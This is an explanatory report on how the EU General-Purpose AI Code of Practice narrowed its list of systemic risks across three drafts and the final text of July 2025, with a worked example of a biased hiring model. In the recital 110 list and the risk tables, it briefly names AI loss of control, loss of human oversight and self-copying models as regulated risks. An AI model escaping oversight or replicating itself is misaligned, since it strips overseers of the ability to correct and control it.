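# How the list of systemic risks changed across the drafts of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

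## What the AI Act calls systemic risk and how the Code was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts, who wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and companies that sign it agree to assess a list of large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks. The list had six entries in the first draft, in November 2024, and four in the text that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Most of the arguments over what belonged on the list came from one definition in the Act and one of its recitals, the numbered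 explanations that precede the articles of an EU law.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose AI models cover models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act sets extra duties for a smaller group of these, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines systemic risk in point 65 as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large, and it must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

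The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an improbable catastrophe can qualify as a systemic risk. A harm that is already occurring can also qualify, because the definition of systemic risk covers "actual" as well as "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

The most restrictive words are "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines such capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 can fall below it two years later as newer models improve. The European Commission likewise described systemic risks, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent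 impact. The Act does not define "specific to". The phrase could mean that weaker models cannot create the risk at all, or only that advanced capabilities make it markedly worse, and which reading to adopt became one of the main disputes during drafting.

A risk can affect the Union market in two ways. The first is through reach, which must be that of the models or their capabilities, not of the risk, because the definition uses the plural "due to their reach". Wide use of a model can therefore count in its own right, and the European Commission's project page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, accordingly describes the models in question as "very capable or widely used". The second is through harm to a protected interest, such as fundamental rights, which in EU law cover privacy and freedom from discrimination.

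The "value chain" runs from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model (the Act calls them downstream providers), to the people who use those products. A harm propagates along the chain when a defect or dangerous ability in one model reappears in many products.

### Which models, and what their providers must do

Article 3(65) concerns risks, while Article 51 governs which models fall under the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the duties apply to a model if technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it.

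The law also presumes, without any measurement of capabilities, that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, added up over the whole of the training). According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a provider (the company or body that places the model on the market) may contest the classification by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk. Computation is an imperfect proxy because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when the state of the art requires it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the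 Digital Omnibus on AI, had amended the Act.

Once a model is in the class, its provider must comply with Article 55(1). According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from the model's development, sale or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Article 55 does not list the systemic risks that the provider must assess.

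The legislators left that work to codes of practice. Article 56 instructs the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" such codes, "taking into account international approaches". In the version on ai-act-law.eu, the subjects a code should cover include "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", together with their sources where appropriate. Recital 116 adds that codes should help to establish a "risk taxonomy". The experts therefore had a clear mandate to draw up a list, but no instructions on how long it should be. The list also could not cover the whole legal duty. In the preambles to the first and third drafts, companies recognise that a gap in the Code would not release them from responsibility for systemic risks.

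### The examples in recital 110

Recital 110 is the closest the Act comes to guidance on what the list should contain. Recitals help courts and regulators interpret the articles of an EU law, but they impose no duties and cannot override an article. Recital 110 opens with a broad and expressly open-ended set of examples: major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety; negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security; and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

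The legislators expected systemic risks to grow with a model's capabilities and reach. They thought the risks also depend on the model's reliability, fairness and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it, and whether someone could remove its safeguards. Several of these conditions reappear in the Code as sources of risk, which the experts kept separate from the risks themselves.

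The recital ends with a more detailed list of matters to which, according to the legislators, international approaches had so far drawn attention:

- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control that arise when a model's behaviour departs from human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example through lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons;
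- offensive cyber capabilities, for example in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- the effects of interaction and tool use, among them the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- the ways in which models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies";
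- the facilitation of disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

Discrimination thus appears twice, as content that a model spreads and as bias that it causes, and "model fairness" is also one of the aggravating conditions. Privacy appears once. A reader of the recital would expect the experts to list both, but a reader of Article 3(65) would first ask whether either harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities, since much weaker systems can also discriminate and leak personal data. The experts had to reconcile the two provisions because the legislators had not.

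### The working groups and their chairs

EU product law normally turns general duties into detailed ones through harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, explained why legislators chose a code of practice for general-purpose models instead. AI safety was a young field, few developers had the expertise to manage the models' risks, and the duties were to apply within twelve months, too soon for the standards bodies to deliver. The Code is therefore provisional, and the experts who wrote it described it in their drafts as a bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

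On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited interested parties to take part in drafting the Code and opened a public consultation. According to Caroli, the Office had at first leaned towards working behind closed doors but changed course after public and political pressure. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first online plenary on 30 September. More than two thirds were academics and individual experts, 21 percent came from industry, and 4 percent were model providers, to whom the duties apply.

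The participants divided into four working groups. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three worked on the rules for models with systemic risk. Group 2 covered identifying and assessing risks, Group 3 covered technical safeguards, and Group 4 covered the companies' internal governance.

Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, whose work included the list of systemic risks, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio chaired Working Group 3 with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar, and Marietje Schaake chaired Working Group 4 with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who received the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Schaake is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who was a fellow at Stanford when the AI Office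 announced the appointments (Euronews, 2024). All thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (hereafter "the chairs") signed the drafts. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the AI Office had selected them for expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", while also considering gender and geographic diversity.

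Providers also had their own meetings with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission justified these meetings on the grounds that providers are the main addressees of the Code. Caroli expected the "true, unfiltered interactions" to happen in these workshops, which would make the working groups less relevant. She was writing when only the first draft existed, so she was judging the design of the process, and her view is not evidence of what the providers obtained from it. For the last round, the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and downstream industry, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

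### Three drafts and a missed deadline

| Stage | Opened or published | Comments due | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | included in the overall total |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | |

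The submission counts come from the chairs' statement in the third draft. Their earlier statement, in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), gives "nearly 430" for the consultation, and the Commission's project page gives "more than 430". The Commission counted over 1,400 participants, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions in the whole process. The consultation and the first two drafts account for 1,117 of the submissions, so close to 500 came later, mostly on the third draft.

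Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs published the second three weeks after comments closed. In between, they presented their work to national experts from the Member States on 27 November and 10 December, and to a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The chairs weighed the submissions and wrote the drafts, and no vote decided the text. The AI Office coordinated the process and gave legal advice. The chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The notes they printed in the drafts are therefore the best public evidence of why they changed the list.

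*Article 56* required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, and at the first plenary the European Commission hoped to finish it in April. The Commission announced the third draft for the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that in early May the AI Office told participants to expect the final text "ahead of August 2025". The chairs delivered it on 10 July, almost ten weeks late. The article's later deadline of 2 August 2025 mattered more in practice, because the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own if there had been no finished and adequate code by then.

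The AI Office and the AI Board of Member State representatives have since assessed the Code as adequate. A provider that signs may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the European Commission (2025) then focuses its enforcement on whether the provider follows the Code. Signing adds no duties beyond the Act's and is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

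The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

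## The four lists and what a listed risk required of a signatory

In every version of the Code, the chairs included a main list of risks that each signatory must assess and a secondary list of other risks to consider. The main list lost two entries, but the rules on the secondary list changed more. Considering the other risks was optional in November 2024, but the July 2025 version required signatories to search for such risks.

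| Text | Main list | Verb for the main list | Secondary list, in brief | Verb for the secondary list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | "will treat" as systemic risks | Major accidents; large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance; other large-scale harm to health, security, rights, the environment and society | "may identify" |
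| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | "commit to treating" as systemic risks | Unreliable infrastructure and systems; privacy infringements and illegal or harmful content; any other large-scale harm | "commit to considering", but elsewhere "are invited to draw from" |
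| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | "shall select" | Risks to public health, safety or public security; to fundamental rights; to society as a whole | "shall additionally select", under two conditions |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | "will identify" | The same fields, as five types of risk, with a longer set of examples | "will draw upon" the examples in a compulsory search |

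The commitments bind only the companies that sign. "Will", "commit to" and "shall" probably carry the same weight, since the chairs' changes between these words from one draft to the next were mostly stylistic. The obligation is weaker where a draft uses "may", "encouraged" or "invited".

In all four texts, a risk that counts as systemic goes through roughly the same process. The signatory analyses how its model could cause the harm, compares the result with a risk level it set in advance, adds safeguards where needed, reports the work to the AI Office and decides on that basis whether to release the model. It sets out its general rules in a Safety and Security Framework, which is the company's standing policy on risk, and records the results for each model in a Model Report.

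### November 2024: six risks and an option to add more

The European Commission's first draft gave its six listed risks equal status. Under Measure 6.1, signatories "will treat" them as systemic risks, so a company could not have argued that cyber offence, for example, fell outside the Act's definition. Measure 8.1, on identifying the risks of a particular model, left slightly more room. Signatories would use the six to "determine and specify" the systemic risks "particularly relevant" to the model. A provider whose model was weak at chemistry might have taken that phrase as permission to set weapons risks aside at the outset. It is at least as natural to read the measure as carrying all six forward, and the chairs dropped the phrase in the next draft.

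For every other risk the operative word was "may". Sub-Measure 10.7 still required signatories to do "significant amounts of exploratory work", such as open-ended attempts by outside experts to make the model misbehave, to find new risks and emerging capabilities. But a signatory that found a new risk this way had no duty to treat it as systemic.

Risk tiers are levels that a signatory defines in advance to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the first draft they applied to the sources of risk, meaning dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other factors, rather than to the listed risks. Under Sub-Measure 9.3, signatories would sort these sources into "tiers of severity", at least one of which had to mark the point at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. For cyber offence, a signatory would therefore have graded its model's ability to find software vulnerabilities,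 not the danger of a large attack. The chairs were still unsure of the scheme and asked participants what the tiers should be, whether a standard was already forming, and whether the word "severity" would cause confusion, since the Act defines risk as a combination of severity and probability.

Sub-Measure 13.2 required a report of the risk assessment, before and after safeguards, and under Sub-Measure 13.8 the AI Office would receive the same report that the signatory used for its own decisions. Signatories did not have to explain which unlisted risks they had considered and rejected. They could go ahead with a model that did not meet their own conditions if they presented a cost-benefit analysis rigorous enough for the risk.

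Among the open questions, the chairs asked which risks they should prioritise "for addition to the main taxonomy", and did not ask which to remove. So in November they seem to have expected the list to grow, but they added no entry in later versions that was not already there in some form.

### December 2024: tiers for every identified risk

The main list in the chairs' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had five entries, because the chairs had moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight. They now called the five entries the "selected" systemic risks. Under Commitment 7, signatories "commit to including" all of them when they identify a model's risks.

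The rules for other risks contradicted each other. In Section 3.3, signatories "commit to considering" a list of additional risks, including major accidents, privacy infringements and threats to economic stability. In Commitment 7, which governs the same step, the chairs only "invited" signatories to draw on that list. Section 3.1 and Commitment 7 also conflicted on the criteria for recognising a systemic risk, such as how fast a harm spreads and whether it can be undone. In Section 3.1 the chairs only "encouraged" signatories to use these criteria, but under Commitment 7 signatories committed to using them. A provider could therefore have justified searching seriously for other risks or hardly searching at all. Haste is the most likely explanation, since the chairs had only three weeks for this draft and admitted in their opening statement that they had worked on individual commitments "rather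 than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together".

The legal blog post *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, published by MediaLaws, criticised the line between risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic and those they "commit to considering". It described the practical effect of the distinction as unclear, and the distinction itself as at odds with the place of fundamental rights in the Act. The post also questioned whether a company should judge what threatens public security or society as a whole. That objection applies to the Act more than to the draft, since Article 55 makes providers assess their own models' systemic risks whatever the Code contains. The complaint about the wording was sound, however, and the chairs did not use either phrase again for the lists.

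The AI Office raised a more basic doubt in a box it added to the draft. It noted that systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that never sign, and suggested that some of the criteria and both lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". Moving the lists there would have made them part of the Commission's own reading of the law instead of terms of a voluntary document. They stayed in the Code, where they bind only signatories.

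The larger change was that risk tiers now applied to the risks themselves. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory would describe and justify tiers for each systemic risk it identified, including at least one at which the risk would be unacceptable. It could define them by the model's capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, or the scale and type of use. Where possible, the tiers would follow "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have let the AI Office compare one company's threshold for cyberattacks with another's. Under Measure 4.4, a signatory would also estimate when it would build a model that reached each further tier.

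These duties applied to every risk a provider identified, whether or not it was listed. A provider that chose to add privacy to its assessment had to set tiers, make forecasts and plan safeguards for it, just as it did for nuclear weapons. Because adding a risk was close to voluntary, this rule gave providers a reason not to add any.

The Model Report had to contain the results of the whole assessment and, under Measure 5.2, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. As in the first draft, signatories had no express duty to account for the risks they had left out. The chairs said they aimed to mark out the risks that would form the "immediate basis" for identification, while leaving "significant flexibility" to add others as those became better defined.

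### March 2025: conditions for the unlisted risks

The main list had four risks in the European Commission's third draft. The chairs had removed discrimination because they thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with it better. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall select" all four for further assessment, unconditionally. A second duty covers other systemic risks, but only if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the model "will pose" the risk and the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

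To identify foreseeable risks, a signatory would consider, "as appropriate", the secondary list, the characteristics of systemic risks and other relevant matters. These included risks seen in similar models, current research and the views of experts and of groups likely to be harmed. The requirement was stronger than the invitation in the second draft, since a risk that met both conditions was now compulsory. But a provider learns what it can foresee only by investigating, and Measure II.3.1 did not specify how thoroughly it had to investigate before concluding that it foresaw nothing.

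Measure II.8.3 partly filled that gap by requiring signatories to document their selection in the Model Report, "including a description of their efforts to select other systemic risks". A company that had made no such effort would have had to tell the AI Office so. This measure introduced the duty for signatories to report their search for other risks, four months before the final text.

The chairs printed their reasons after each group of measures. On Measure II.3.1, they wrote that participants had asked for a clearer scope and process, and that they had "cautiously balanced" guidance to signatories against the need for a practical and feasible procedure. The process was clearer, because one rule had replaced December's two contradictory instructions. In the note, the chairs did not explain why feasibility required the first condition, when a short compulsory survey of the secondary list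 would also have been practical.

In another note, under the secondary list, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the rest of the text to accommodate additional risks that providers "may choose" to assess, because they wanted to avoid fixing "an inappropriately small set" of risks at a time of high uncertainty. Under Measure II.3.1, however, a signatory had to assess any risk that met the two conditions. The note suggests that the chairs expected additions to be rare and to depend largely on the provider's willingness.

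The chairs also relaxed the rules on tiers. Every identified risk still needed criteria for deciding whether it was acceptable, but under Measure II.1.2 only the four listed risks needed tiers. The chairs explained that participants had told them tiers might not be appropriate for other risks. This is reasonable, because a company can describe and test for successive levels of skill at cyberattacks, but it is much harder to define levels of damage to the environment or to freedom of expression. Dropping the requirement also made it easier to add a risk, which removed some of the disincentive in the second draft.

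The drafters also removed the common scale, on the grounds that it contradicted signatories' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The two did conflict, but removing the scale resolved the conflict entirely in the companies' favour, and it affected the listed risks as much as the others. Measure II.4.1 now also distinguished listed risks from added ones by requiring signatories to use their best efforts to express the four listed risks through quantitative indicators that would give early warning of the next tier.

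For each selected risk, whether listed or added, Measure II.3.2 required at least one scenario describing how the model could lead to the harm and from which sources.

### July 2025: a compulsory search

Under Measure 2.1 of the final text, signatories identify the four "specified" systemic risks without first applying a test, and search for further systemic risks in three steps (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025). Zacherl's *Code of Practice* is an unofficial site where one of the vice-chairs reproduces the Code.

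The signatory first compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It works from five types of risk, which match the protected interests in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. It must consider three kinds of information. The first is general evidence, which it can gather through literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews or surveys of the people affected. The second is what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is information from the AI Office, the scientific panel, or other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose.

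The signatory then analyses the characteristics of each candidate risk, including its sources. Finally, it decides which candidates are systemic risks by applying the three tests of Article 3(65): whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread along the value chain.

Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. They include major accidents, risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, and concentration of power. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, also read this step as a duty, writing in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that signatories "must identify" potential systemic risks by compiling a list from these types.

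"Draw upon" is still vague. A signatory that never looked at the examples would break its commitment, but one that looked at all of them and included only three in its own list might not, because the chairs did not require signatories to list every example.

Once a signatory has identified a risk, the final text treats the two tracks almost alike. For each identified risk, the signatory must develop scenarios, run state-of-the-art tests of the model, and estimate the risk's probability and severity. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model for each risk too, unless the signatory can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or has searched for evaluators and found none. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The final text no longer includes the first draft's cost-benefit route.

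The remaining difference between listed and other risks is in how signatories define tiers. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may use other criteria only if such tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four listed. The main effect of listing a risk is that signatories must analyse it, even if they then conclude, for example, that their model adds almost nothing to the danger of a radiological attack.

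Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the process the signatory used to look for risks of the five types. For the risks the signatory identified, the report must also include the estimates, the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

### What changed between March and July

The final text therefore requires more work on unlisted risks than the third draft did, even though the main list has the same four entries. The March draft required a signatory to select another risk if it could reasonably foresee that the model "will pose" one. The July text requires it to compile a list of risks that "could" be systemic, whether or not it already foresees any, and to take account of information from the AI Office. If the Office published evidence that a certain type of model was causing a new harm, signatories with similar models would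 have to consider that harm when identifying risks, even if the Code had not been amended.

Tiers are again the normal method for unlisted risks, except where they do not fit. In March the chairs had excused signatories from tiers for all unlisted risks, on the grounds that tiers may be inappropriate for some risks. The new rule is closer to that reason than the March rule was.

The search for risks also recurs more predictably. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to carry out the full assessment, which begins with identifying risks, at least before they place a model on the market and whenever certain conditions for updating the Model Report arise. For a company's most capable models, one of those conditions is that six months have passed, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. In the third draft, the chairs had replaced a fixed six-month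 cycle with updates after a material change. Signatories need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still sound, so a second search may be brief.

The duty to report is no stronger than in the third draft and may be weaker in one respect. The third draft required signatories to describe their "efforts to select" other risks, whereas they now have to describe only the process they followed. A provider could describe that process accurately without explaining why it rejected each candidate risk. The AI Office can ask for more, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record the key decisions in their risk assessment and produce the record on request. The public has no right to request it. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and these summaries describe results, so they need not mention a risk that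 a company considered and dismissed.

The chairs included no notes on their changes in the final text. In the accompanying statement they mentioned only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", referring to the whole Safety and Security chapter. The compulsory search may have been a concession to those who had wanted a longer main list, but this is an inference from the fact that the chairs kept the list at four and gave the omitted risks a place in the procedure.

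However, the signatory itself decides, in the last step of the search, whether a candidate is a systemic risk. It could consider twenty risks in good faith, find that none is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and finish with the same four it started with. Under one recital, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition. Another invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is incomplete. These recitals make a careless dismissal harder to defend, but they leave the decision to the signatory.

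### A biased hiring test under the four texts

Suppose a provider is preparing to release a model that falls under the systemic-risk rules. The provider's tests show that the model ranks otherwise identical CVs lower when the applicant's name suggests a foreign origin, and the provider expects recruitment companies to build products on the model. In the Code's terms, the bias is a model tendency, which is a source of risk. The possible systemic risk is large-scale illegal discrimination.

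Under the first draft, the provider has to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, even without the test. It traces how the bias could lead to harm, for example through a screening product that many employers use. It then sorts the bias itself into tiers of severity, decides at what point it would be intolerable without safeguards, and plans those safeguards. It gives the AI Office the results from before and after mitigation. The provider can argue that the effect is small, but it can hardly argue that discrimination is not its responsibility.

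The second draft starts from the same point but imposes heavier duties. Its entry on discrimination gives the "widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decision systems" as an example, which describes hiring well, but the entry leaves out intentional misuse, such as an employer instructing the model to reject foreigners. The provider must set tiers for the risk of discrimination, name one as unacceptable, and estimate when its future models might reach tiers that the current model has not. Where possible, it must choose tiers that can be compared with those of other companies.

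In the third draft, discrimination is no longer on the main list, so the provider must decide whether it can reasonably foresee a systemic risk specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Non-discrimination is among the examples on the secondary list, and the test result is evidence that the harm is foreseeable. But much simpler hiring software can also be biased, so the provider may well conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models. In that case, this part of the Code does not require it to produce a scenario, acceptance criteria or safeguards for the risk. It must still document its selection in the Model Report, including its efforts to find other risks. If it concludes that the risk is specific to advanced models, it must carry out the full assessment, although it may use criteria other than tiers.

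Under the final text, the provider would find it hard to leave discrimination off its list of candidate risks. The examples include non-discrimination, and Measure 2.1 requires the provider to consider relevant information about its own model, including the CV test. It next considers the sources of the risk, and the chairs list both "discriminatory bias" and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights among them. Only then can it decide, on the same ground as in March, that the risk is not systemic, and it must describe its process to the AI Office.

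If the provider decides that the risk is systemic, it has to develop scenarios, run rigorous tests, normally bring in outside evaluators, and hold back the model until the risk is acceptable. Tiers might not suit this risk, because Measure 4.1 defines them by capabilities and a bias is not a capability. The provider could instead set a different criterion, such as a maximum gap between groups in the CV test.

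A provider that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk may have to reconsider after releasing its model. If the model's involvement in a recruitment product leads to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, Measure 9.3 requires the provider to send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning of that involvement. This applies whether or not the provider had identified discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft set the same deadline. Under the final text, the provider must also take the incident into account the next time it searches for systemic risks.

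## The test that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities

The provider in the hiring example could set discrimination aside because much simpler software is also biased. The chairs applied similar reasoning to the main list. In March 2025 they wrote that they had narrowed it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a phrase from the definition in Article 3(65). They added that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had dropped. The phrase had been in the Act from the start, but it carried more weight in each successive draft of the Code.

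| Consideration | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the most advanced capabilities | No criterion | One consideration among several | Condition for every unlisted risk | Essential |
| Significant impact | No criterion | Consideration | Consideration | Essential |
| Reach of the model | No criterion | Consideration, as one route to significant impact | Absent | Contributing |
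| Spread along the value chain | No criterion | Absent | Absent | Essential |
| Speed, cascades, irreversibility, large harm from few actors | Speed and cascades, as descriptions only | Considerations | Considerations | Contributing |
| International recognition, assessable by providers, established practice | No criterion | Considerations | Absent | Absent, though the chairs cite "international approaches" |

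### A list before its criteria

In the first draft the chairs named six risks without explaining how they had chosen them, and asked participants which "considerations or criteria" should decide whether a risk is systemic. The draft had a section on the "nature" of systemic risks, with eight dimensions such as intent, novelty, speed and visibility. The section could not exclude any risk, because every dimension covered both extremes, so a risk could be gradual or sudden, intentional or unintentional. The dimension for a risk's origin listed "model distribution" as an alternative to "model capabilities", so the chairs evidently accepted at that stage that a systemic risk could come from how widely a company spreads a model.

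Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave three groups of considerations as the basis for the list. One group repeated the statutory definition but left out its last condition, that the risk can propagate at scale along the value chain.

Another group concerned the nature of the risk. The neutral dimensions of November had become features that count in favour of listing:

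- the harm can arrive faster than defences and decision-makers can respond;
- it can set off further harms across several systems or parts of society;
- it is impossible or very difficult to undo;
- a small number of people or events can cause a great deal of it.

None of these features is in Article 3(65), although recital 110 mentions chain reactions. They fit a cyberattack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen much better than they fit discrimination, because the harm from discrimination usually builds up over thousands of separate decisions by many employers, banks and public bodies.

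The remaining criteria were practical. A risk should be sufficiently recognised in major international documents. The chairs gave four examples: the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body and a paper by the OECD. Providers should be able to assess the risk with methods that exist or could reasonably be developed, even if they could not always reduce it themselves. Finally, someone, such as a provider or scientist, should already have shown that at least some aspects of the risk can be assessed.

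Discrimination did well on the practical criteria, since recital 110 lists bias among the risks identified by international approaches and researchers had tested language models for it for years. Loss of human oversight was almost the reverse, because it could be irreversible and could cascade, but the methods for assessing it were young in 2024. Together, the three groups of criteria can explain why both risks were on the December list. However, the chairs did not show how any of the five risks scored, and the list had hardly changed since November, when they had published no criteria. Outsiders cannot know whether the criteria produced the list or were mainly a justification written afterwards.

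### The "sharpened" list of March 2025

In the third draft the chairs deleted the practical group, explaining in their note that these points could change over time and differ between signatories. A provider's ability to assess a risk does differ between signatories, because a large laboratory can run tests that a start-up cannot, but international recognition is the same for every company. Recognition does change over time, but so do the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the chairs kept the criterion based on those capabilities.

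The deletion had advantages. A new danger would have failed the practical test simply because no international body had written about it and no one yet knew how to measure it. But the deletion also removed the group of criteria that discrimination met best, in the same draft that dropped discrimination from the main list.

In a note under the main list, the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Specificity had already been the first consideration in December, when discrimination was on the list, so either the chairs had changed their view of discrimination or they were applying the test more strictly. They published no comparison of discrimination with the four risks that stayed, and in the note they did not distinguish the risks that failed the test from those they thought other laws covered better.

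Measure II.3.1 also made specificity a condition for the risks that signatories would add themselves, and worded it more narrowly than the Act. In the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities "of general-purpose AI models", which refers to the class. Measure II.3.1 required the risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the provider's own model, so two companies could have reached different answers about the same risk because one had a stronger model. The considerations on the nature of systemic risks, which were to guide the selection, no longer mentioned reach.

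### Essential and contributing characteristics

The final *Code of Practice* divided the criteria into two groups. The three "essential" characteristics are the tests of Article 3(65), which a signatory applies at the end of its search. One of them, spread along the value chain, had not been among the chairs' criteria before. The chairs also undid the narrower wording of the March draft by referring to the articles instead of the provider's own model.

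Another six characteristics are "contributing". Four come from the December draft, including speed and asymmetry. The two new ones are that the risk increases with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier, and that it increases with the model's reach. The chairs did not specify how much weight a contributing characteristic carries, only that all the characteristics "inform" the identification of systemic risks. The word "essential" implies that a risk lacking any of the first three is not systemic, however fast or irreversible it is.

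If growing with capabilities is only a contributing characteristic of a risk, then being "specific to" high-impact capabilities must mean something more, or the new entry would be redundant. A signatory could therefore accept that its model's bias gets worse as the model gets more capable and still conclude that the bias does not meet the essential test. The text also permits a cautious signatory to argue the opposite, that the contributing characteristics are evidence for the essential ones.

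The chairs wrote that they had derived the four listed risks from the protected interests, the nature and sources of systemic risks, and international approaches. As in the drafts, they did not go through the risks one by one.

### Five to fifteen providers

The chairs also tied the phrase to their assumption, from the first draft onwards, that the rules would cover only a small number of models and providers. They warned that if this proved wrong, they might have to change the Code significantly, for example by concentrating the duties on the models with the largest risks. In March they thought that information from the AI Office had confirmed the assumption. In their statement with the final text, they put the number at "about 5-15 providers" and wrote that they had repeatedly told the AI Office about this figure.

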